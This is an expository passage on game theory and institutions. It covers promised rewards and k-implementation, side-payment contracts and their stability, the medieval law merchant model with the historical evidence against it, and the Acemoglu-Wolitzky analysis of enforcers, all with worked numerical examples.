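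## A mediator that pays: promised rewards and contracts

An outsider with no power to fine anyone can still promise rewards, like the interested party in Monderer and Tennenholtz's work. Such a promise can change what people do even if the outsider never has to pay.

In the game where two countries choose between war and peace, suppose an outsider promises to pay 3 to any peaceful country whose neighbour attacks. If its neighbour is peaceful, a country still gets 4 from peace and 3 from war. If its neighbour attacks, it now gets 3 from peace instead of 0, and still gets 2 from war. Both countries therefore choose peace, whatever they expect of each other, so the outsider pays nothing.

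### What the outsider ends up paying

Monderer and Tennenholtz assume only that no player uses a dominated action, one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. The outsider has a list of acceptable outcomes and promises each player a non-negative payment for each combination of actions. The promises are a k-implementation if every outcome that can then occur is acceptable and requires the outsider to pay at most k in total.

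For a single outcome z, the lowest possible cost is

k(z) = Σᵢ maxₐ [uᵢ(a, z₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(z)].

Each term is the most that player i could gain by departing from z while the others stick to it. If everyone complies, the outsider has to pay each player at least this much, or that player would depart. The outsider can promise any amount for cases in which someone else departs, because those cases won't arise.

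In a Nash equilibrium nobody can gain by departing, so every term is zero. An outsider can therefore secure, at no cost, any Nash equilibrium in which players don't randomise, but no other single outcome. The outsider also eliminates the other equilibria, such as mutual war, which a mediator can't do if it plays for those who sign up and sees only who has signed.

A mediator can also use promised payments to get players to follow private advice. In Aumann's example, each player follows the best advice only if they expect the other to follow it. Suppose the mediator promises each player 3 for obeying when the other disobeys. Obeying is then at least as good as disobeying whatever the other player does, so both obey and the mediator pays nothing. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that a mediator can secure every correlated equilibrium this way.

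### The price of cooperation

Mutual cooperation in the standard prisoner's dilemma is not an equilibrium, so the outsider must pay to implement it. Each player could gain 1 by defecting, so the formula gives a price of k = 1 + 1 = 2. The outsider could promise each player 1 if both cooperate and 2 if only that player cooperates.

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
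| **Row player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| **Row player defects** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now as good as defecting if the other player cooperates, and better if the other player defects, so both cooperate and the outsider pays 2. Cooperation raises the players' total payoff from the game itself from 2 to 4, so the payments equal the whole gain. An outsider that valued each unit of this gain as much as its own money would only break even. Making cooperation only a Nash equilibrium, rather than a dominant action, wouldn't be cheaper, because each player would still need 1 to give up defecting.

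A fine is cheaper than a reward here because nobody pays it when both cooperate. But rewards can be well worth their cost when the gains from cooperation are large compared with the temptation to defect. If mutual cooperation brought 10 each and a lone defector got 11, the outsider would still pay only 2, and the total would rise from 2 to 20.

### How promises can go wrong

Free promises can secure bad equilibria as easily as good ones. An outsider who wanted war could promise 2 to any country that attacks alone. Attacking a peaceful neighbour would then bring 5, while staying at peace would bring 4. Both countries would choose war, and their total payoff would be 4 instead of 8. This outsider would also pay nothing, because neither country would be attacking alone. In *Manipulation in Games?*, Eidenbenz, Oswald and colleagues show that a malicious outsider can often hurt the players by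 more than it spends.

If one outsider promised 3 to victims while another promised 2 to lone attackers, the game would have two equilibria without randomising, each with one attacker and one victim. Both outsiders would have to pay, and neither would get what it wanted. Monderer and Tennenholtz leave competition between outsiders as an open problem, along with mistakes by players, which could also force an outsider to pay for a promise that was supposed to cost nothing.

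They also worry about collusion. In one example, two users choose between a fast and a slow service provider. A user alone on the fast one gets 6, and a user alone on the slow one gets 4. If both choose the same provider, each gets half as much. To separate them, the outsider promises the first user 10 if both choose the fast provider, and the second user 10 if both choose the slow one. The first user is then always better off with the fast provider and the second with the slow one, so the outsider pays nothing.

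But if the users planned together, they could both choose the fast provider and collect the promised 10. Their total would be 3 + 3 + 10 = 16 instead of 10, and the first user could share the money with the second. Smaller promises of 2 to the first user and 5 to the second avoid this. They are still enough to separate the users, and triggering either one would bring the pair a total of at most 9.

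Private information can make the goal impossible at any price. In another example from Monderer and Tennenholtz, a player privately learns which of two situations has arisen, and the outsider wants a different action in each. The outsider sees only the action, so it has to promise the same payments in both situations. To make the first action the better choice in the first situation, it must promise at least 7 more for that action than for the second. To make the second action the better choice in the second situation, it must promise at least 1 more for the second action than for the first, so no set of promises works in both situations.

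An outsider can sometimes avoid this difficulty by rewarding something it can check. A complete bid in an auction of 20 goods would have to value more than a million combinations, so bidders might prefer to keep to a shorter agreed list. The outsider can check whether a bid keeps to the list, though not whether the stated values are honest. It promises a large sum to each bidder who keeps to the list if any other bidder does not. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that for a standard kind of auction and suitable lists, this promise makes honest bidding within the list a dominant strategy, and the outsider ends up paying nothing. The result requires that the auction never give bidders goods that add nothing to the value they stated.

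### Finding the cheapest promises

k(z) is easy to calculate, but the problem is much harder when the outsider would accept any of several outcomes. A promised payment costs the outsider nothing if it is due only when another player takes an action that the outsider has already made irrational. The cost of discouraging one action therefore depends on which others the outsider discourages, and the number of combinations to consider grows exponentially.

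Monderer and Tennenholtz offered a proof that finding the lowest cost is NP-hard, which means roughly that no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. They turned each logical formula into a two-player game in which promises costing at most 2 were supposed to exist exactly when some assignment of true and false to the formula's variables made it true. Eidenbenz, Pignolet and colleagues reported that such promises also exist for formulas that no assignment makes true, so the proof fails.

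Deng, Tang and Zheng (2016), in *Complexity and Algorithms of K-implementation*, gave a correct proof of NP-hardness for games with six players. Their proof for two players assumes that players reject an action if some lottery over other actions is better. *Game Implementation* (2022) proved that the original problem is NP-hard for two players, even if the only question is whether the cost can be zero. It also proved NP-hardness for finding the cheapest promises that keep every outcome on the list possible, a version that Monderer and Tennenholtz had thought they could solve efficiently.

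### Payments the players promise each other

Players could also pay each other instead of relying on an outsider's money. If each player in the standard prisoner's dilemma promises the other 1.2 for cooperating, cooperation becomes dominant. A player facing a cooperator gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − 1.2 = 1.8 by defecting. A player facing a defector gets 1.2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. When both cooperate, the two payments cancel out.

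This resembles a common reading of the economist Ronald Coase, that parties who can bargain freely will reach an efficient agreement. But *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) shows that players do not always choose to make the promises that efficiency requires, even if everyone knows all the payoffs and a court enforces every promise.

In their example, two people can each contribute to a public good at a cost of 5. The first contribution is worth 4 to each of them and the second is worth 3.

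| | Column player contributes | Column player doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player contributes** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Row player doesn't** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

If each promises the other 2 for contributing, both can contribute in equilibrium and get 2. But the row player can do better with different promises. They promise to hand back whatever the column player pays them, which cancels the column player's promise, and to pay the column player 1.1 for contributing alone. The row player's best choice is now not to contribute, which brings 4 − 1.1 = 2.9 if the column player contributes. The column player does contribute, because that brings 1.1 − 1 = 0.1 instead of 0.

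Either player can get almost 3 this way, whatever the other has promised. Their total never exceeds 4, so if both contribute, at least one gets 2 or less and would have gained by promising something else. Therefore, no fixed pair of promises that leads both to contribute is stable.

The standard prisoner's dilemma is a borderline case. A lone defector gets 3 but would have to pay the other player at least 1 to cooperate, which leaves at most 2, the same as mutual cooperation. Promises of 1 each can therefore be stable, but only with equal payoffs, since a player who got less than 2 could gain by defecting and paying the other to cooperate. If a lone defector got 3.1, the promises would no longer be stable, because a player could get more than 2 this way.

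Promises can make the outcome worse even in a game that already has an efficient equilibrium. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives an example using a version of Chicken in which two drivers approach each other.

| | Column player swerves | Column player goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player swerves** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Row player goes straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

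The total payoff is highest, at 3, when the row player swerves. But the row player can promise to pay the column player 20 if the row player swerves. Going straight then becomes the row player's dominant strategy, so the column player's best response is to swerve. The row player gets 2 instead of 1 and never has to pay the 20, but the total falls to 2. The promise commits the row player to going straight, which leaves the column player worse off.

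Players can do better when only some kinds of contract are allowed. Earlier researchers found that players could reach efficient contributions by promising to match each other's donations. Jackson and Wilkie point out that these models allowed only certain kinds of promise, and that players would want to make other kinds if they could. Where unrestricted promises fail, Jackson and Wilkie expect institutions to develop, such as limits on side contracts, or third parties who hold bonds or settle disputes.

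### Contracts that everyone has to accept

The row player's tricks work because the column player can't refuse them. A contract could instead take effect only if both players sign it, like the contracts that Tewolde and colleagues let language models write. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, such a contract could require any defector to pay the other player 2. Both would sign, since they would get 2 each by cooperating under the contract and only 1 each by refusing it. More generally, Yamada (2003), in *Efficient equilibrium side contracts*, proves that if players can accept or reject offers and the contracts between pairs of players depend on one another, any combination of actions with the highest total payoff can occur in equilibrium.

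Geffner and colleagues first consider a similar rule, under which players make promises and any single player can then cancel them all. They illustrate it with this game.

| | Column player chooses A | Column player chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player chooses A** | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| **Row player chooses B** | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

The only equilibrium is for both to choose A. If both choose B, they have 7 to share. If the column player had no right to cancel, the row player might promise only 1 for this outcome. That would raise the column player's payoff to −2, which is just enough to make mutual B an equilibrium but worse for the column player than the original 0. With the right to cancel in place, the row player could promise 6, which would leave the row player with 4 and the column player with 3. If the row player promised anything else, the column player would cancel and both would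 choose A.

### Small promises in rounds

Players usually can't cancel other people's binding contracts, so Geffner and colleagues propose another safeguard. Players make promises in rounds, with a low cap on what each can add per round, and another round takes place only if everyone agrees. In the example, with a cap of 1, the row player promises in each of six rounds to pay the column player 1 more if both choose B. The payoffs for that outcome go from (10, −3) to (9, −2) after the first round and reach (4, 3) after the sixth. If the row player does anything unexpected, the column player ends the rounds and both choose A.

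The cap keeps this threat credible because a player who deviates alone from mutual A loses 2, and promises in a single round can offset at most 1 of that. Mutual A therefore remains an equilibrium after any one surprise, and the other player has time to respond.

Geffner and colleagues prove that this works for any original game with a non-degenerate Nash equilibrium, meaning roughly that small changes in the payoffs leave a similar equilibrium in place. For any division of the highest possible total that gives each player more than this equilibrium does, the rounds of promises have an equilibrium with exactly that division if the cap is small enough, and all the threats in it are credible.

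They also show that players can promise to destroy some of their own payoff, instead of paying each other, and still reach any outcome that they all prefer to some Nash equilibrium. In the standard prisoner's dilemma with a cap of 0.25, each player could promise in each round to destroy another 0.25 of their own payoff if they defect alone. After four rounds a lone defector gets only 2, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, and nobody destroys anything in it. If either player skips a promise, the other stops the rounds and both defect.

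### Who gets the gains

The rules for making contracts also determine how unequal the result can be. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, the arrangements that need no outside money have the following limits.

| Arrangement | Most that one player can get | What the other then gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Each player makes promises separately, in a single round** | 2 | 2 |
| **A mediator plays for those who sign up, without payments** | 2.5 | 1 |
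| **Both must accept a contract with payments** | 3 | 1 |
| **Players make small promises in rounds** | Just under 3 | Just over 1 |

With payments, both players can cooperate every time and divide the full 4 as they like. Without payments, a mediator can favour one player only by letting that player defect some of the time. A player who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer could therefore use payments to demand nearly all the gains.

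People don't always accept such offers. *Side-Payments and the Cost of Conflict* reports laboratory experiments in which one party could offer another a payment to avoid a costly conflict. In theory, responders would accept binding offers that strongly favoured the proposer. In the experiments, binding offers reduced conflict, but proposers offered more equal terms than predicted, and responders still rejected 30% of the offers.

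Geffner and colleagues' result doesn't determine how the gains are divided either. They acknowledge that players might each hold out for a larger share, and suggest agreeing on a default for such cases, such as an equal split.

### Money that everyone values and someone enforces

All these arrangements require a payoff that players can transfer. Monderer and Tennenholtz measure every payoff in a common monetary unit, so that a payment can make up for any loss. This assumption is reasonable for two firms but less so for two countries fighting over a holy site. The payer also needs enough money. The outsider who promises 3 to the victim of an attack never expects to pay, but a country that doubts the outsider can pay may still attack out of fear.

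With three or more players, the players may be unable to reach an efficient contract even when one exists. Watson (2024) constructs games in which outsiders can verify only part of what the players do, and the players form contracts through a network of links. Some possible contracts would support efficient behaviour, but no procedure for making contracts has an equilibrium that ever leads to it. Written contracts can also omit relevant facts.

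Someone has to make sure that players pay what they promised. Jackson and Wilkie assume a court that can see what the players did and enforce their promises. Geffner and colleagues' procedure could use a mediator that collects the promises, ends the rounds when a player objects and makes the transfers afterwards. *Side-Payments and the Cost of Conflict* also considers offers that nobody enforces, for which the theory predicts that proposers will offer nothing and conflict will always break out.

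## A judge who keeps records: the medieval law merchant

Courts usually collect promised payments by force. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) describe a judge who can't force anyone to pay but keeps traders honest by recording who has refused. They had in mind the law merchant, the commercial rules of medieval European traders, and the fairs of Champagne in what is now north-eastern France. These fairs were the centre of Europe's long-distance trade for much of the 13th century. A merchant could sell poor goods there and leave before the buyer noticed.

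In the model, each deal is a prisoner's dilemma. The examples below subtract 1 from every payoff in the standard version, which leaves the incentives unchanged. Two people each get 1 if they trade honestly, and 0 if they both cheat or don't trade. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the victim loses 1.

### Why traders need records

Traders who keep changing partners can keep each other honest if everyone knows how the others have behaved. Suppose a trader who cheats must let their next partner cheat them, and then regains good standing. Cheating gains 1 today but turns the next deal from a gain of 1 into a loss of 1, so traders gain nothing by cheating if 2δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/2, the same threshold as for two players who meet every round. The next partner is willing to carry out the punishment because cheating is profitable.

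In a large community, merchants may know nothing about a new partner. Milgrom and colleagues consider the extreme case where no two traders ever meet twice and nobody sees anyone else's deals. A trader's behaviour today then has no effect on how later partners act, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to cheat. Informing everyone about every deal would solve this, but it would be very expensive. Instead, the judge tells each trader only whether the next partner has refused to pay a judgment.

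### One period with the judge

Each period has six steps. The costs in the table come from one of Milgrom and colleagues' own examples.

| Step | What happens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Query** | Each trader may ask the judge whether the partner has any unpaid judgments | Q = 0.5 |
| **Trade** | Each trader is honest or cheats | |
| **Appeal** | A trader who made a query may complain to the judge | C = 0.5 |
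| **Judgment** | If the complaint is valid, the judge awards the victim damages of J = 0.5 | |
| **Payment** | The cheat pays or refuses | f(J) = 1 |
| **Recording** | The judge adds any unpaid judgment to a permanent record | |

Paying damages of 0.5 costs the cheat 1 because half the value is lost in the transfer. This might happen to a merchant whose wealth is in land or distant goods. The model assumes that the judge always discovers who cheated and, for now, that the judge is honest.

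In equilibrium, traders with clean records query the judge and then trade honestly if their partner has also queried and has a clean record. Otherwise they cheat, which amounts to refusing to trade. Victims complain to the judge, and cheats pay the damages awarded. The incentives are easiest to check from the last decision back to the first.

A cheat who pays loses 1 now. One who refuses can never trade honestly again, and gives up 1 − Q = 0.5 in every later period. Those later losses are worth 0.5 × δ/(1 − δ) today. The cheat pays if this is more than 1, so he pays at δ = 0.8, where it is 2, but refuses at δ = 0.6, where it is 0.75.

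The victim has already lost the money, and complaining costs another 0.5. Complaining is barely worthwhile because the victim expects to collect 0.5 in damages. A higher award would make it more attractive, unless the award were so high that the cheat would refuse to pay. Victims would then stop complaining, and the judge would never hear about the cheating.

A trader who expects to pay damages has no reason to cheat. Cheating brings 2 − 1 = 1, the same as honest trade.

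Making a query is harder to motivate, because a trader who checks a partner's record mainly helps to deter that partner from cheating other people. Milgrom and colleagues solve this by allowing a trader to appeal to the judge only after making a query. A trader who skips the query has no protection, so the partner will cheat. Spending 0.5 on a query therefore secures a deal worth 1.

Self-interest is also enough to make a trader shun someone with an unpaid judgment. That person has no good standing left to protect and will cheat, so an honest partner would lose money.

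### How patient traders must be

If α is what a lone cheat gets, all these incentives hold when

(1 − Q) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ max[α − 1, f(C)].

The left side is the value of future trade, and the cost of paying damages must not exceed it. That cost must also be at least α − 1, the gain from cheating, and at least f(C), the cost of paying an award that just covers the victim's appeal. In the example both lower limits are 1, so a suitable award exists only if δ ≥ 2/3. At δ = 0.8, any award between 0.5 and 1 will do.

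The next table shows how the threshold changes with the costs, if half the value of any payment is still lost in the transfer.

| Gain from cheating | Cost of a query | Cost of an appeal | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 3 | 0.90 |

The last row is another example from Milgrom and colleagues. In it, cheating brings seven times as much as an honest deal, yet traders who are patient enough stay honest.

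When everyone follows the plan, nobody complains or pays damages, so traders pay only for the query. Each trader keeps 1 − Q per period, which is half the gain from trade in the main example. Milgrom and colleagues argue that informing people costs something in any system that relies on boycotts. They think the judge keeps this cost low because traders ask only one person one simple question, but they don't claim to have proved that no cheaper system exists.

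Universal cheating also remains an equilibrium. If traders expect no honest deals in the future, they have no reason to pay a judgment, so nobody has a reason to complain or make queries.

### A judge who wants a bribe

The judge receives part of the query fee and might want more. Suppose the judge demands a bribe from an honest trader and threatens to report falsely that the trader has an unpaid judgment. Milgrom and colleagues show that the trader may refuse to pay, even if the judge is certain to carry out the threat and the trader can't warn anyone else.

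In their equilibrium, a trader who has never paid a bribe refuses and makes no query that period. The trader misses one deal and the judge loses one fee, so the judge gains nothing by asking. A trader who does pay expects the judge to demand all the profit from every later deal. With no future profit to protect, that trader might as well cheat today's partner and ignore the judgment, which yields 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 minus the bribe. Refusing yields nothing today but 0.5 in every later period. The trader therefore refuses even the smallest bribe if

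0.5 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1.5,

or δ ≥ 3/4. Traders with a δ between 2/3 and 3/4 are patient enough to be honest with each other, but not to resist the judge. At δ = 0.7, for example, a trader would pay any bribe of less than 1/3.

It is harder to stop a guilty trader from bribing the judge to hide an unpaid judgment. With the record hidden, a new partner would have no warning, so the trader could make 1.5 by cheating them and offer the judge a share. Milgrom and colleagues consider this the most difficult kind of corruption to deter, and they leave it unsolved.

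### What the records of the fairs show

Merchants at the Champagne fairs did not have to make queries. Milgrom and colleagues argue that controlling entry served the same purpose, because anyone inside the fair could be presumed to have paid any judgments against them. They add that judges there had to keep awards below the value of attending future fairs.

Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, reply that the fairs had no private judges. The counts who ruled Champagne were appointing fair-wardens by the 1170s, and by the 1260s these officials could confiscate goods, impose fines and jail people. Merchants could also use the counts' ordinary courts, town courts or church courts, which competed for their business. One priory had jurisdiction over the autumn fair at Provins for only seven days, and its court usually sat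 until midnight on the last day to get through its cases.

English evidence also shows officials using force. Sachs (2002), in *The ‘Law Merchant’ and the Fair Court of St. Ives*, studied the court of a large fair that belonged to the abbot of Ramsey. The court's surviving rolls date from 1270 to 1324. The abbot's men collected payments, seized the goods of defendants who didn't appear and took others to jail. Merchants helped reach judgments, just as unfree tenants did in the manorial courts of the time. Kadens, in *The Medieval Law Merchant*, adds that fairs generally took place in or near towns that already had courts, and that the lord who owned a fair appointed officers to run it.

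Milgrom and colleagues allow for some of this in the original paper. They mention that a local lord could appoint the judges and that the fairs jailed merchants caught cheating. But their model is about merchants who have already left the fair, when nobody there can seize them or their goods.

Even then, the wardens, who were public officials, could write to the authorities where a debtor was staying and, after at least three letters, threaten to ban merchants under those authorities from the fairs. But Edwards and Ogilvie found no evidence that the wardens used such bans to enforce merchants' contracts before about 1260, by which time the fairs had flourished for 80 years. The procedure was also slow and unreliable. The authorities in London put the wardens off for seven years over one debt, and those in Florence once replied that they were too busy.

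Edwards and Ogilvie suggest that merchants paid their debts before 1260 because a debtor who fled could avoid prosecution only by staying away from the fairs for good, which would usually have cost him more than the debt. Merchants in the model pay judgments for a similar reason, except that a debtor who returned to the real fairs faced a court that could arrest him rather than a boycott. The evidence therefore counts heavily against the private judge, but much less against the idea that fear of losing future trade kept merchants honest.

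### One law for all merchants?

Much of the historical dispute is about a different claim, that medieval merchants across Europe shared a single body of law that they had made themselves. Dyble (2025), in *The Twentieth-Century Origins of the Medieval Lex Mercatoria Thesis*, reports that the debate has continued on and off for at least 120 years, and that archival research has produced virtually no evidence of such a law. At St Ives, according to Sachs, "law merchant" meant a mixture of local custom and contemporary ideas of fair dealing. Kadens points out that some merchants did have their own courts. Flemish guilds told their members to take disputes with one another at English fairs to a judge the guild had elected. But Kadens thinks this suggests that traders preferred their own town's rules to any universal law.

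The model requires one judge whose records traders consult and rules clear enough for the judge to tell who cheated, but not a universal law.

The private law merchant still has defenders. Leeson and Smith (2011), in *The Law Merchant and International Trade*, maintain that authorities did not enforce commercial contracts, so international merchants set up courts to judge each other's disputes. That is hard to reconcile with the records from Champagne and St Ives. Benson (2010), in *It Takes Two Invisible Hands to Make a Market*, argues more broadly that merchants develop their own law wherever commerce emerges, and gives colonial America as one example. This argument doesn't depend on what happened in Champagne.

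A more modest defence of the model is that it is useful wherever officials cannot enforce agreements, even if its account of the history is wrong. Almendares (2025), in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, acknowledges doubts that the medieval code existed but stresses that officials could do little about a cheat who had left town.

### When exclusion is enough

A record can replace force only if traders expect to come back. A merchant making one last trip has no future trade to lose and will ignore any judgment. Merchants who rarely come back also have little to lose, because a long gap between deals means a low δ.

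Exclusion must also leave a trader worse off. Suppose that a trader with an unpaid judgment could earn 0.3 per period at another fair, where nobody sees the record. By refusing to pay, the trader would then lose 0.2 per later period instead of 0.5, and the threshold for δ in the main example would rise from 2/3 to 5/6. Milgrom and colleagues consider it a weakness that their model covers only one trading centre. They think a large fair has an advantage, because merchants could cheat at a small rival and still return to Champagne in good standing.

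Finally, queries must be cheap relative to the gains from trade. In the model, traders pay for one in every period, even if nobody cheats, so the total cost grows with the volume of trade. A state that can seize a debtor's property makes these queries unnecessary. Milgrom and colleagues therefore suggest that state courts mattered because they made enforcement cheaper, not because contracts had been unenforceable without them.

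But a ruler with the power to punish cheats can also take honest merchants' goods. The French crown took over Champagne in 1285. In January 1297, during a conflict with Flanders, royal officials arrested all the Flemish merchants at one of the fairs and sold their goods for the king's benefit. Edwards and Ogilvie blame such policies for the fairs' decline. Tax revenue from five of the six fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–9.

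## An enforcer who must be given a reason to punish

An official with the power to make debtors pay may still fail to use it. Hurwicz took the title of his Nobel lecture from the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it useless to set guards over an unfaithful wife because nobody could trust the guards. In Plato's *Republic*, written about five centuries earlier, a character calls it absurd for a guardian to need a guard. If Juvenal was right, every guard needs another guard, without end.

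Hurwicz thought the chain could end in several ways. Some people dislike corruption enough to stop it in others, and a society can try to choose them as judges. Voters can remove officials who tolerate corrupt subordinates. Ambition can help too. In one case he described, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until higher judicial officials arranged a sting that also advanced their careers. Three guards might also watch each other in a circle, with the first watching both the treasure and the third guard. The circle works only if being watched keeps a guard honest, so each guard still needs a reason to watch.

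In *Sustaining Cooperation*, the economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky analyse an enforcer whose only reason to punish is to protect its own share in the cooperation.

### A group without an enforcer

In the model, the members of a small group meet every period. Each producer chooses an effort level x, which costs the producer x and is worth f(x) to every other member. Everyone sees each producer's effort. Each additional unit of effort adds less benefit than the last. The examples below use f(x) = √x and a discount factor of δ = 0.3, which means the members are rather impatient.

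In a single period, every producer does best by making no effort. If there are k + 1 producers and no enforcer, the most effective threat is for everyone to stop working for good as soon as anyone shirks. A producer who keeps working gets k × f(x) − x per period. One who shirks saves x today and gets nothing from tomorrow on. Shirking doesn't pay if

x ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × [k f(x) − x],

which simplifies to x ≤ δk f(x). The most effort the group can sustain is therefore the x at which x = δk f(x).

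With five people, k is 4, so √x = 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 and x = 1.44. Each person gets 4 × 1.2 − 1.44 = 3.36 per period.

### What the enforcer stands to lose

Suppose one of the five gives up production and becomes the enforcer, which leaves k = 4 producers. The enforcer benefits from the producers' effort like everyone else. After seeing what each producer did, the enforcer can spend y to hurt a shirker by g(y). Punishing brings the enforcer no immediate benefit, so an enforcer who cared only about the current period would never punish.

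Acemoglu and Wolitzky's solution is a plan they call one-time enforcer punishment. If a producer shirks, the enforcer punishes that producer once, and everyone returns to normal in the next period. If the enforcer fails to punish, all producers stop working for good.

A producer who shirks saves x and suffers g(y), so producers work if x ≤ g(y). An enforcer who skips a punishment saves y but loses k f(x) in every later period. The enforcer therefore punishes if y is no more than the present value of those losses. At the highest level of effort, both conditions hold exactly:

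x = g(y) and y = δk f(x)/(1 − δ).

Let g(y) = y, so that each unit the enforcer spends hurts the shirker by one unit. This is a limiting case, because Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that extra spending on punishment does less and less harm. Then √x = 0.3 × 4/0.7, or about 1.71, and x is about 2.94, twice the effort the group could sustain without an enforcer. The enforcer gets 4 × 1.71 = 6.86 per period from the producers' work. Losing this from the next period on would be equivalent to losing 6.86 × 0.3/0.7 = 2.94 today, which is exactly what the enforcer spends on a punishment.

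The enforcer makes so much difference because it can punish someone again every time they shirk. Without an enforcer, someone who shirks in every period loses the others' cooperation only once, since there is nothing left to withdraw. In carrying out each punishment, the enforcer can give up as much as all future cooperation is worth.

At the maximum, producers and the enforcer are both indifferent about complying, but asking for slightly less gives each a definite reason to comply. If the group asks for an effort of 2.5 and a punishment of 2.6, a producer who shirks ends up 0.1 worse off, and the enforcer gives up 2.6 to protect future benefits worth about 2.71.

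If the enforcer fails, the collapse is self-enforcing, because nobody gains by working alone and an enforcer with nothing to protect won't punish. But the collapse also hurts the producers, who would all prefer to forgive the enforcer and start again. If they expect to do so, the threat of collapse is no longer credible. Acemoglu and Wolitzky mention that other researchers therefore study only plans in which a breakdown stays limited.

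The threat can be milder when several enforcers can punish each other. If one fails to act, producers stop working for one period, the other enforcers punish the one who failed, and cooperation then resumes. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also describe a hierarchy in which each level of enforcers punishes the level below, and only the top level has to fear a collapse of cooperation. This resembles Hurwicz's example of the voters, since the chain of guards ends with the people the guards protect.

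### Why the producers should not punish too

Acemoglu and Wolitzky's main result is that if an extra unit of enforcement effort hurts a shirker by at least one unit, deterrence is weaker when the other producers also withdraw their effort for a while than when only the enforcer punishes the shirker.

Suppose the other producers reduce their effort after an offence, so that the shirker loses benefits worth 1. The enforcer benefits from the same work, so it also loses 1. This makes punishing less rewarding, so the most the enforcer is willing to spend on it falls by 1, and the shirker's punishment falls by g′(y), the harm done by the last unit spent. The total penalty therefore changes by 1 − g′(y). If g′(y) is greater than 1, the shirker is better off than if the producers had gone back to work.

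The same reasoning applies to repeated punishment. The enforcer could punish a shirker for several periods in a row, but someone who expects punishment anyway has no reason to work in the meantime. At the maximum, returning to work is as unpleasant for the shirker as being punished again for idleness, since each lowers a producer's payoff by 2.94 in the example. The enforcer is better off if the shirker returns to work, because otherwise the enforcer would lose the 1.71 that this work brings in each period and would be willing to spend less on punishment.

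### Weaker enforcers

When enforcement is less effective, the other producers should help punish shirkers. One way is repentance, where the shirker, after being punished by the enforcer, works at the normal level for one period while the other producers rest. This is like the rule among traders that a trader who cheats must let their next partner cheat them.

With full repentance, the shirker's penalty includes a period without the others' effort, but the enforcer also has less to look forward to:

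x = g(y) + δ(k − 1) f(x) and y = [δk/(1 − δ) − δ(k − 1)] f(x).

The table shows the highest effort that five people, including the enforcer, can sustain under each plan. Without an enforcer, the figure is 1.44.

| Harm per unit of enforcement effort | Punishment only | Punishment and repentance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 1.71 |
| 0.8 | 1.88 | 2.41 |
| 1 | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| 1.1 | 3.56 | 3.22 |

The two plans are equally good when each unit of enforcement effort does one unit of harm. When it does only 0.5 units, relying on the enforcer alone is worse than having no enforcer.

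If the first units of enforcement effort each do more than one unit of harm and later ones do less, the best plan may lie in between. Under that plan, the enforcer adds effort until another unit would do exactly one unit of harm, and the other producers reduce their effort for a period without stopping.

During repentance, the enforcer loses as much as the shirker when the others rest. Ostracism, which excludes only the shirker, can avoid this loss if people can withhold the benefits of work from an individual, as they can with favours or shares in a joint project. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's 2015 version of *Sustaining Cooperation* analyses this case, where γ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the benefit that everyone else loses when a producer excludes someone. In a small group with one enforcer, punishment alone is best if each unit of enforcement effort does at least 1/γ units of harm. Otherwise,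 the best plan adds one period of ostracism.

With the enforcer who does only 0.5 units of harm per unit of effort, the group can sustain an effort of 3.09 if the others lose nothing through exclusion. That effort falls to 2.35 if they lose half the benefit and to 1.71 if they lose all of it, the same as with repentance.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky predict that societies with effective enforcement will rely on specialists, while others will combine specialists with community pressure. They use "effectiveness" to mean how easily and safely an enforcer can investigate, catch and punish an offender. They don't mean how cruel the punishment is, since early societies had many instruments of torture. Enforcement is probably easier in a modern state, where one officer can also watch over more people.

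### Whether an enforcer is worth a producer

A group that appoints an enforcer also loses that person's production. The next table compares groups of five and ten people, again with g(y) = y.

| | Five people, no enforcer | Five people, one enforcer | Ten people, no enforcer | Ten people, one enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Effort per producer** | 1.44 | 2.94 | 7.29 | 14.9 |
| **Payoff per producer** | 3.36 | 2.20 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
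| **Enforcer's payoff** | | 6.86 | | 34.7 |
| **Total payoff** | 16.8 | 15.7 | 170.1 | 178.5 |

The enforcer doubles each producer's effort in both groups, but the total payoff falls in the group of five and rises in the group of ten. A larger group loses a smaller share of its workforce, and more people benefit from each producer's extra effort. With these numbers, an enforcer raises the total payoff in groups of eight or more.

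Even in the group of ten, the producers are worse off with an enforcer. They do the extra work, while the enforcer gets the benefits without producing and, as long as everyone complies, without having to punish anyone. Producers gain only in groups of 14 or more. In the group of ten, the enforcer could compensate the producers for their loss and still be better off, but an enforcer who keeps less of the gains has less reason to punish. In the group of five, having an enforcer lowers the total payoff, so no transfer could leave everyone better off than without one. Acemoglu and Wolitzky do not model how the group decides whether to appoint an enforcer or whom to appoint.

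They prove that an enforcer raises the most effort a group can sustain if its members are patient enough, the group is large enough or punishment is effective enough. But extra effort is worthwhile only up to the efficient level, where one more unit brings the other members just what it costs the producer. This level is x = 4 in the group of five and x = 20.25 in the group of ten. With δ = 1/2, a group of any size in this example could reach the efficient level without an enforcer, so appointing one would only lose it a producer.

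### When people see only part of what happens

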